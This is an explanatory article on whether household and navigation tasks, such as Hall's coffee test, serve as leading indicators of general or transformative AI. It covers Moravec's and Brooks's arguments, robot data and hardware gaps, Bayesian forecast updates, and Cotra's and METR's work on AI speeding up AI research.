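# Household and navigation tasks as milestones for forecasting general AI

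## The milestones and what makes a leading indicator

Physical milestones are household or navigation tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, folding laundry or finding the way through a building, that people have proposed as signs of progress in artificial intelligence. Language and reasoning milestones, such as passing an exam, proving a theorem or completing a software project, can be met entirely on a computer. Forecasters have long mixed the two. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Chores appeal as milestones because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with the perception and movement that people find easy, yet easily do much that people find hard. A robot that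 could cope with a stranger's kitchen would seem to have something that a chess program lacks. It is harder to say whether its arrival would also give early warning of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the answer depends partly on how the milestone was worded.

### The coffee test

The best-known physical milestone is making a cup of coffee. In July 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told an interviewer that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", a remark that Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quoted and attacked a few days later. Wozniak argued that a person needs ten or twenty years of life to learn everything the job takes: walking up to a house, getting the door open, going the wrong way and turning back, finding the kitchen, and recognising what might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program all that, so a machine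 would have to learn it, partly by watching people make coffee. *An Unachievable Goal?* replied that a difficult task can still be programmed. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, never learned the game as Garry Kasparov did; its programmers did the learning and put the results into the machine. A coffee-making robot must therefore be a general learner if Wozniak was right, but might be a very elaborate appliance if his critic was.

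According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and writer on machine ethics, turned the remark into a test, which he proposed at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Researchers there were drawing up a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and wanted tasks that no hand-coded, single-purpose program could do. Hall's text, in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, starts with a robot at the door of an ordinary house or flat. The robot must ring the bell or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room.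 The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes has to, since it cannot guess how a stranger takes their coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

Vision, speech, grasping and planning were all established research topics by then. Hall thought the hard part was combining them without the usual laboratory set-up, because the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". He measured the robot against a ten-year-old child, who he guessed could manage in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in various kitchens.

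*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall wrote with eleven co-authors, then included the test as one of seven scenarios for measuring progress, alongside others such as learning new video games and working through a school reading curriculum. This version added some smaller tasks for the robot: noticing that it has knocked at the wrong door or is not welcome, avoiding bumping into pets, and working out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not. Hall had first called the test a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle for beginners, for AI with a body. The 2012 article called it the equivalent of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The difference matters for forecasting because AI should clear an early hurdle well before it reaches human level, but would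 pass a test of roughly human-level ability only once it was already there, too late to give any warning.

### Transformative AI and other terms

The larger change at issue is the arrival of transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He deliberately allowed for AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that greatly accelerated science could qualify even if it were unable to do housework, though definitions differ on whether transformative AI must be able to do physical work.

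The term AGI has the same ambiguity. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors, so a system could score 100% without being able to lift a cup. Adams and colleagues instead treated coffee-making as a special case of being able to do most paid jobs.

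A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The usual score for robots is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) covers a wide range of tasks. In one, the robot presses a coffee machine's button to start the flow and again to stop it, while the lighting changes. In another, it gets a request such as preparing dinner or hosting guests, along with notes on the household's habits and storage, and has to work out the subtasks. If the objects, rooms or instructions weren't in the robot's training, success shows that it can transfer what it learned to new situations. Hall uses an unfamiliar house to require this transfer.

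A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts as a model of images and text, which engineers then train on robot data until it turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It takes in images and uses tools, but it wasn't built specifically for robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction and reports that both kinds of model now control robots. The difference matters for forecasting because a VLA may need little more than a large stock of robot demonstrations to make coffee. If a frontier language model makes coffee, the same system that writes software has also done a household task, which is better evidence about AI in general.

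### Four tests of a leading indicator

A leading indicator regularly comes before the event it is used to forecast. A coincident indicator arrives with the event, and a lagging indicator comes after it. To count as leading, a physical milestone should come before transformative AI, correlate with it, be hard to achieve with machines built only for that task, and be clear enough for observers to judge whether it has been met.

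Order in time is the hardest of these to check. Economists can call a statistic leading because it has repeatedly turned before recessions. There is no such series of AI transformations, so anyone who expects capable household robots to arrive before one has to argue from mechanism or from the order in which smaller advances have arrived. The order also depends on which event the milestone names. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to clean people's homes. Selling such a service, running it without human help, and having it in most homes are three different events, and the last could come many years after the others because households and firms are slow to adopt expensive machines. A robot's first unaided success in an unfamiliar kitchen could be a leading indicator even if mass adoption turned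 out to be a lagging one.

A leading indicator also has to move together with the transformation it is meant to predict. Most milestones stand in for something harder to measure, and we tend to choose them based on our experience with people. A person who plays excellent chess or passes a bar exam usually has other abilities too, but a machine may not. Although Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Adams and colleagues point out that it could not apply the skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. A milestone is more informative if it requires an ability that current systems lack and that transformative AI would need. Counting milestones is no substitute, because several can test roughly the same ability, as pouring coffee, tea and orange juice do. A graded measure, such as the share of unfamiliar homes in which a robot succeeds, also helps, since a single success may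 be a fluke.

The coffee test is especially vulnerable to narrow machines. Fortune (2023) reported from a New York bar where a robot called ADAM worked as the barista, standing in one place while human staff did whatever it could not. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about general intelligence from such a robot. Hall had anticipated this problem. He conceded that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but if they only wanted coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. He argued that the only economical way to pass the test in any house would be to build a robot that learns, and that such a robot could learn other chores too. Adams and colleagues went on to say that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat.

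This is a decent argument, but it rests on relative costs, and companies now pay for a lot of narrow practice. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee, in order to train humanoids. A firm with enough money might pay for enough practice to teach a robot to make coffee without teaching it to do laundry. Testing in an unfamiliar house still gives some protection against this, because endless practice with one cup teaches a robot little about a stranger's cupboards. Adding more chores to the test helps less than one might expect, because a robot could use what Adams and colleagues warned of as a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a selector on top. A stricter test would pick several houses at random after the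 designers had finished their work, ask for laundry and a cooked meal as well as coffee, and give the robot about as much briefing as a house-sitter gets.

Clear judging matters once someone claims that a robot has passed. In 2025, the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* presented a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen. The Engineer reports that the robot is an arm with seven joints and that it searches for a mug in drawers whose opening mechanisms are new to it, which is real transfer. TechSpot watched Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, make an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. A headline writer could say that either robot had passed the coffee test, but Hall would have wanted to know whether it came in from the street, whose kitchen it was, and who else was involved.

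In University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says that most of the humanoids people see are either remotely controlled or confined to specific paths and chores. When 1X launched its home robot Neo, a person was steering it from off to the side. Hall ruled out physical help but did not mention remote operators, and he set no number of houses, time limit or required success rate. His test would need all of these before two people could safely bet on it. Tests that are easier to judge also tend to be easier for narrow machinery to pass. Anyone can tell whether a robot has pressed a button, but a very simple device could do it. Hosting guests demands far more of the robot and is also much harder to judge.

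### How far a milestone should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form, with T for "transformative AI arrives within five years" and E for what the forecaster has observed about the milestone, it reads:

odds of T after seeing E = odds of T before × (chance of E if T is true ÷ chance of E if T is false)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the observation than the other.

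In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the transformation is near. She thinks a certain milestone had a 30% chance of being reached by now if the transformation is near, and a 10% chance if it is not. If robots have reached the milestone, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability becomes 0.75 ÷ 1.75, about 43%. If they have not, the ratio is 70% ÷ 90%, about 0.78, and the probability falls to about 16%.

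Now suppose a narrow machine could pass, making the chances 60% and 50%. Reaching the milestone then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the forecast to about 23%. A third milestone, also invented, usually comes late, with chances of 4% and 2%.

| Invented milestone | Chance reached by now if transformation is near | Chance reached by now if it is not | Forecast if reached | Forecast if not reached |
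|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass narrowly | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| Open to narrow machines | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Usually late | 4% | 2% | 33% | 20% |

People tend to get the last column wrong. Failure to reach the milestone that usually comes late barely changes the forecast. So robots' inability to do some chore is reassuring only if they probably would have been able to do it by now, had the transformation been near. On these numbers, failure to reach the milestone open to narrow machines is nearly as informative as failure to reach the better milestone, but success is much less informative. A forecaster should also be wary of applying the full ratio twice, because if the same ability lets a robot make both coffee and tea, the second success adds very little evidence.

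### Scoring forecasts that name a date

Signed forecast error is the predicted year minus the actual year, so it is negative when the forecast was too early and positive when it was too late. The roboticist Benjie Holson, for example, designed a set of household challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that robots did almost all of them in the first three months, so his error for the hardest challenges completed by then was as much as +15 months.

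When a predicted event has not happened yet, only a minimum for the forecast's error can be calculated. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, writing in December 2026, list this among the forecasts that have so far proved too optimistic. The prediction was therefore at least six years too early (2020 minus 2026 is minus six), and this minimum grows with each year that it remains unfulfilled. Leaving such cases out, or recording minus six as the final error, would make forecasts look more accurate than they were. The problem also distorts comparisons between fields, because an average of minimum errors understates how premature the forecasts were in fields where machines have not yet reached the milestones, while the errors are exact in fields where they have.

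Some predictions cannot be scored at all. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the "real market" for personal robots was ten years away, and the size of the error depends on what counts as a real market. A single robot could prove Wozniak's "never" wrong, but the error could not be measured in years because he gave no date.

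## Theoretical arguments on whether physical skill comes before general intelligence

Whether a capable household robot should arrive before general intelligence, with it or after it depends on why housework is hard for machines. The roboticists Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University and Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both concluded from evolution that reasoning builds on seeing and moving. Other researchers agree that seeing and moving are hard, but attribute the difficulty to things that only robots need, such as hands, touch sensors and recordings of movement. If they are right, a machine could become generally intelligent and still be unable to do housework.

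### Moravec's evolutionary argument

Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that AI researchers were shocked in the early 1970s when they attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks from a table, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but any machine roboticists could build to move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

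Moravec thought that people misjudge whether physical skill or reasoning is harder. Their ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain for these skills. Nobody admires them because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and held that it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

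Physical skill could be very hard to build without being the foundation of anything else, so Moravec needed a separate argument that intelligence depends on it. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) drew one from zoology. Plants, sponges and clams stay in one place and show little sign of intelligence. Octopuses, birds and mammals move about, and they evolved intelligence separately, long after their lines of descent split. He concluded that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility", because a travelling animal keeps running into new situations. That may well be true of evolution, but it may not apply to AI, because AI companies can train their systems on a very large store of recorded human knowledge, which evolution did not have.

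In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) also gave an engineering reason for building the robot first and adding the reasoning program last. He pointed out that a medical diagnosis program needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment, because its symbols mean nothing until a person interprets them. A robot that already modelled its surroundings could connect the symbols to the world without a person's help.

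### The retina estimate and the robot timetable

Moravec got his dates from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. He began with the retina, which biologists understood well and whose job resembles that of a robot vision program. The calculation in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) goes like this:

1 million edge or motion detections per image × 100 instructions each × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second for the retina

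1 billion × 100,000 (the brain's size divided by the retina's) = 100 trillion instructions per second for the brain

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which played chess roughly as well as Garry Kasparov using the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but the check is weak because he had no independent way to measure that efficiency. The estimate is also sensitive to how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s he scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion instructions per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he later scaled by volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold.

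Even so, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power has held up well. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the number of synapses and their firing rates to estimate that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, similar to one H100, a chip for AI data centres. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of that range. He had expected hardware this powerful in the 2020s, although in cheap machines.

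He expected robots to pass through four generations on the way there. The dates below come from his 1991 essay, and the computing power figures come from his 2000 essay.

| Generation | Dates | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | Main ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 5 billion | Lizard | Runs fixed programs for simple chores |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100 billion | Mouse | Learns from reward and punishment |
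| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 trillion | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 trillion | Human | Reasons abstractly |

He illustrated the differences with a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef for Stroganoff. The owner of a first-generation robot has to move it elsewhere or ask the software company for a fix. A second-generation robot gradually learns to chop with its other hand. A third-generation robot bangs its elbow only in simulation, many times, before it starts to cook.

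Moravec repeatedly pushed back his forecast for the first general-purpose home robots. According to a reader's review, his 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted one within ten years, or by 1998. In 1991 he expected such machines between 2000 and 2010, in 2000 he suggested perhaps 2010, and in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) he suggested perhaps 2020. In September 2026 Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, still found robots mostly in test facilities and demo videos, with no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people could try. The forecasts of 1998, 2010 and 2020 were therefore too early by at least 28, 16 and 6 years, respectively. Moravec's date for human-level machines moved much less. The opening of the 1988 book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038, and in 2003 he expected human-scale intelligence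 before 2050. He thus went from expecting household robots 40 years before human-level machines to expecting them at most 30 years before.

A lack of computing power cannot explain the delay. Even at the bottom of Erdil's range, an H100 does 20,000 times the 5 billion operations per second that Moravec thought enough for simple chores. He wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* that adequate arms and other moving parts already existed, but that robots lacked an artificial brain. By the 2020s, engineers had enough computing power for that brain but still had no universal robot.

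### Brooks and the physical grounding of intelligence

Brooks reached a similar conclusion but was less interested in computing power. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he disputed the assumption that intelligence consists of operating on symbols supplied by a perception system, arguing that the right description of a scene depends on the task. In a classic AI puzzle about a monkey reaching for bananas, the program is given a world of boxes, bananas and the relation of being above something. This description would not help with a task that requires knowing whether the bananas are rotten.

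Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, through sensors and motors rather than typed input. He built robots in layers, each of which produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer of his first robot, Allen, steered it away from obstacles. The next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places, while the lowest layer continued to steer it away from obstacles. Brooks hoped to build much more intelligent machines by adding layers.

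His evidence for this order was how long each stage of evolution took. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates only around 550 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. By his reckoning, agriculture is 19,000 years old and writing less than 5,000. He inferred that language and reason are fairly easy to add once a creature can move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

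Brooks considered the objection that symbols were the key invention, so AI researchers can skip the physical skills that took evolution so long. He replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than his physically grounded ones. That comparison was fair in 1990, but it covered only two kinds of hand-designed program, and Brooks distinguished his approach from neural networks in a footnote. It therefore tells us little about a neural network trained on trillions of words. A defender of Brooks can say that such a network is grounded indirectly, through the people who wrote the words, who had bodies. If so, a machine can get the benefit of a body without having one, and Brooks's argument no longer gives us a reason to expect the household robot first.

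Hall's coffee test, which Adams and colleagues called the equivalent of a Turing test, applies the embodied view to measuring AI by having the machine act in a house instead of holding a conversation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI, by contrast, lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In Brooks's view, that change left out the hardest part of the problem, though people who think these difficulties are specific to robotics will find it sensible.

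### The case that robots have problems of their own

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and says that robotics has no equivalent public stock. A robot has to learn from recordings that pair what its cameras see with what its motors do. People often make these recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the session. Each recording takes up the time of a robot and an operator, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful.

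Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the shortfall in robot training data at 100,000 years. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) converts the text and images used to train large vision-language models into the time a person would need to read or view them all, about 100,000 years. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots working at once had produced in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to have as much data as chatbots. The reading time is about right for text alone. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, and Potter says that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

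This measures the gap but is a poor forecast of when it will close. Going from one year of data to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings. If the stock doubles every year, that would take 17 years, or eight and a half at the six-month doubling time that Potter reports for language datasets. The type of data also matters. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years, but the data came from sorting parcels, which is poor preparation for kitchen work. People also learn to make coffee with far less than 100,000 years of practice. Erdil infers that the brain has important algorithmic advantages over current AI, since AI systems already use more data. If researchers found algorithms that learned as efficiently, robots would need far fewer recordings, and language models would presumably improve as well.

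Goldberg says that simulation, the natural shortcut for training robots, works well for flying, walking or doing backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, which depends on friction and small deformations at the point of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet extract finger movements from it precisely enough to train robots. This suggests that robots should reach navigation milestones well before household ones, because moving through a building mostly requires avoiding contact with objects.

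Hardware is also a problem. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and can bend in some two dozen ways, according to Newman. Some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways, but none match the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one robotic fingertip, but the sensors don't stand up to heavy use. Moravec, who thought adequate arms already existed, seems to have underestimated the difficulty. Brooks himself is now sceptical, and in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he expects that the money going into training humanoids won't make them dexterous. According to The Robot Report, Tesla's Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang are among those who believe that an approach like the one behind chatbots will produce humanoid butlers within a few years.

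A household robot also has to work nearly every time. Moravec found that customers rejected transport and security robots that got stuck in a corner or wandered off after a month of flawless work, though they would forgive a lapse after six months. If a home robot does 50 small jobs a day, six months without a failure means about 9,000 successes in a row, so it can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's rule of thumb that robots need more than ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine. By that rule, a home robot would take more than twenty years after the first demonstration to reach the 99.99% reliability that Moravec's customers would accept. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* suggests that progress takes this long because developers discover problems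 one after another. For example, they cannot learn how a self-driving car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane.

A robot's mistakes can also injure people directly, for example if it falls on someone, while a chatbot can do harm by giving bad advice. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds and hand breakable cups of coffee to frail residents, and argue that this will remain fiction without progress on robot safety.

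### The three predicted orders

Some of the abilities household robots lack are not specific to robotics. Newman's list includes replanning when a child runs into the kitchen and knowing how the householder likes dinner cooked, and an AI that ran an office would need much the same abilities. Irpan (2024), in *tragedies of reality*, argues under the heading "The hard problems of robotics are not unique to robotics" that reality is more complicated than code, and that robot programmers are constantly simplifying it into abstractions that code can act on. Learning from real-world failures is not specific to robots either. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss it for travel-booking agents as well as self-driving cars.

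A little notation keeps the possibilities apart. Let R be the year in which the robot-specific ingredients, such as hands, touch and movement data, become good enough for chores. Let g be the year in which AI has the general abilities that chores require, and G the year in which it has general intelligence. General intelligence includes those abilities, so g cannot be later than G. A robot needs both kinds of ingredient, which gives:

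year in which robots can do the chores = the later of g and R

Physical skill arrives before general intelligence if the intelligence needed for chores and the necessary hardware and data are both ready first. If chores require everything that general intelligence requires, physical skill and general intelligence arrive together, as long as the hardware and data are ready. Physical skill arrives last only if the hardware and data are ready later than general intelligence. In Brooks's view, general intelligence has to wait for the hardware and data, because intelligence needs a body to develop from.

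As an observation about the present, Moravec's paradox shows only that household robots still lack something they need, which could be an ability that general intelligence also requires, something specific to robots, or both. If robots fail in unfamiliar kitchens because AI lacks common sense, the failure is evidence that general intelligence is some way off too, since it also requires common sense. If they fail because their fingertips wear out, general intelligence could arrive next year without any improvement in housework. The paradox therefore implies that capable household robots will arrive later than general intelligence only if what they lack is specific to robots.

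| Predicted order | Reason | Physical milestones are | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical skill first | Intelligence grows out of perception and movement | Leading indicators | AI with no robot experience does most expert computer work while robots still fail at chores |
| Both together | Chores and expert work need the same missing abilities | Coincident indicators | General models improve greatly, but robots that use them do no better in unfamiliar homes |
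| Physical skill last | Robots need hands, touch and data that general intelligence does not | Lagging indicators | Robots keep house in strangers' homes before AI can do most computer work |

The evidence so far is against the view that physical skill comes first. Newman wrote in September 2026 that virtually all the visible progress in AI was in work that can take place inside a computer, which is close to the opposite of what Brooks and Moravec expected. It is harder to choose between the other two views. If general models could do chores on existing hardware with very little robot data, that would suggest that what robots lack is a general capability. Experiments in which language models control robots test this directly. If success in unfamiliar homes instead rises with the amount of robot data, regardless of which language model the robot uses, that suggests robots lack something specific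 to robotics.

Even if physical skill comes after general intelligence, the delay might be short, because a generally intelligent AI could help design better robot hands and simulators. If Brooks's rule about reliability still held, however, the delay would be decades.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule

Many forecasters use Moravec's paradox more loosely, as a rule that whatever people find easy will be hard for AI, and whatever they find hard will be easy for it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacked this rule in the AI as Normal Technology essay. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarizes his view as being that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists more than it reflects facts.

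Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or judging the brightness of an image, because these are boring. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so anyone who looks only at those will find the claimed pattern.

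Narayanan also cites computer vision as a precedent. People used it as an example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. Narayanan concludes that assuming robotics will stay hard is false comfort, since a similar breakthrough could happen there at any time.

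Machines could recognise objects about a decade before they could talk fluently, which also counts against the evolutionary explanation. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old and language is very recent, so if older skills were harder to automate, machines would have talked fluently long before they could recognise objects. The supply of data explains the order better, since the internet was full of pictures for machines to learn from.

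Erdil's version of the argument is more careful and withstands most of these objections. He expects a skill to be automated later if it is old and has been under intense natural selection, and sooner if AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. As a rough test, he suggests comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. A large gap, as in mathematical research, suggests that evolution never optimised the skill. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Newman's description 21 months later fits that order. But it would also fit if evolution were irrelevant and only data mattered, because programmers had put huge amounts of code online, while plumbers had not recorded their hand movements.

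So Narayanan is right that a list of what people find easy is no basis for a forecast. His objection is weaker against someone who expects robots to come late because touch sensors and movement data are in short supply, since engineers can measure those shortages. Narayanan's own explanation is close to Brooks's. He suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the sort of knowledge animals have built up. That fits poorly with 2026, when AI advanced mainly at work done on computers.

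Erdil thinks comparisons with the brain are most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all, where forecasters may have no other evidence. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, once machines reach some minimal competence, extrapolating from their existing performance is often a more reliable way to predict how fast they will improve. Robots that sometimes manage a chore in an unfamiliar kitchen have reached that level, so their measured success rates should now count for more than the evolutionary argument.

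## Models of economic transformation and whether they need robots

A robot's success in an unfamiliar kitchen is more relevant to some AI forecasts than to others. An AI with the mental abilities of an educated adult could exist without any robots, but an AI industry would need them to run without people. Definitions of general AI based on paid work or economic growth fall between these two in how much they depend on robots.

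### What the definitions require

Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of human-level AI gives equal weight to ten areas of cognition, taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. In October 2025, they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released that year, at 57%. They left out motor skills, but some of the abilities they test would be useful in a kitchen, such as keeping track of one's location and knowing what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which a household robot would need to do to learn where the cups go. A robot can therefore fail at chores because it lacks a cognitive ability included in the score. However, they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

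OpenAI defines general AI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Cotra 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*). Taken literally, this covers cleaning, nursing and building as well as office jobs. Whether AI could do "most" of this work without robots depends partly on whether work is measured by wages or by hours, since measuring by wages gives more weight to well-paid desk jobs.

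AI does not yet seem to meet this definition, even for desk jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but AI's economic effects remained muted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

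Other definitions are based on AI's effect on the world, as in Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a century of progress compressed into a decade. In economic terms, an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 19 times larger in a century. To grow that much in ten years, it would have to grow by 34% a year. This definition does not mention robots, but it is hard to see how an economy could produce 19 times as much without far more physical work.

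### Research first, robots later

One route to such a transformation starts with AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the steps in a 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to progress in a field if all the people stopped working, and what would happen if all the machines did. Let H be the percentage of progress lost without the people, and M the percentage lost without the machines. Her three milestones are then:

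- Adequacy: H falls below 100%, so machines can make at least some progress alone.
- Parity: M exceeds H, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: H falls below zero, so progress would speed up without the people.

H and M can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines need each other. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors can't farm by themselves. Similarly, AI can speed up research enormously before it can do research alone.

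Cotra applies three milestones (adequacy, parity and supremacy) first to AI research and then to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She expected AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, in about 2031. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

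Cotra expects the AIs that emerge from this process to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. Automating production would then mostly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. If she is right and robots needed only a thousandth of the data, Goldberg's data gap would shrink from 100,000 years of recordings to 100, which 100 robots could make in a year. More efficient learning would not stop fingertip sensors from wearing out, so the step from AI to robots is the part of the argument that most needs evidence from robotics.

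### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The first part of this route is already under way. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's tentative guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If these central figures are right, each year now brings an extra 0.9 years of progress at the earlier pace, about 0.7 of which is due to AI.

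The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts it at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and notes that it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up.

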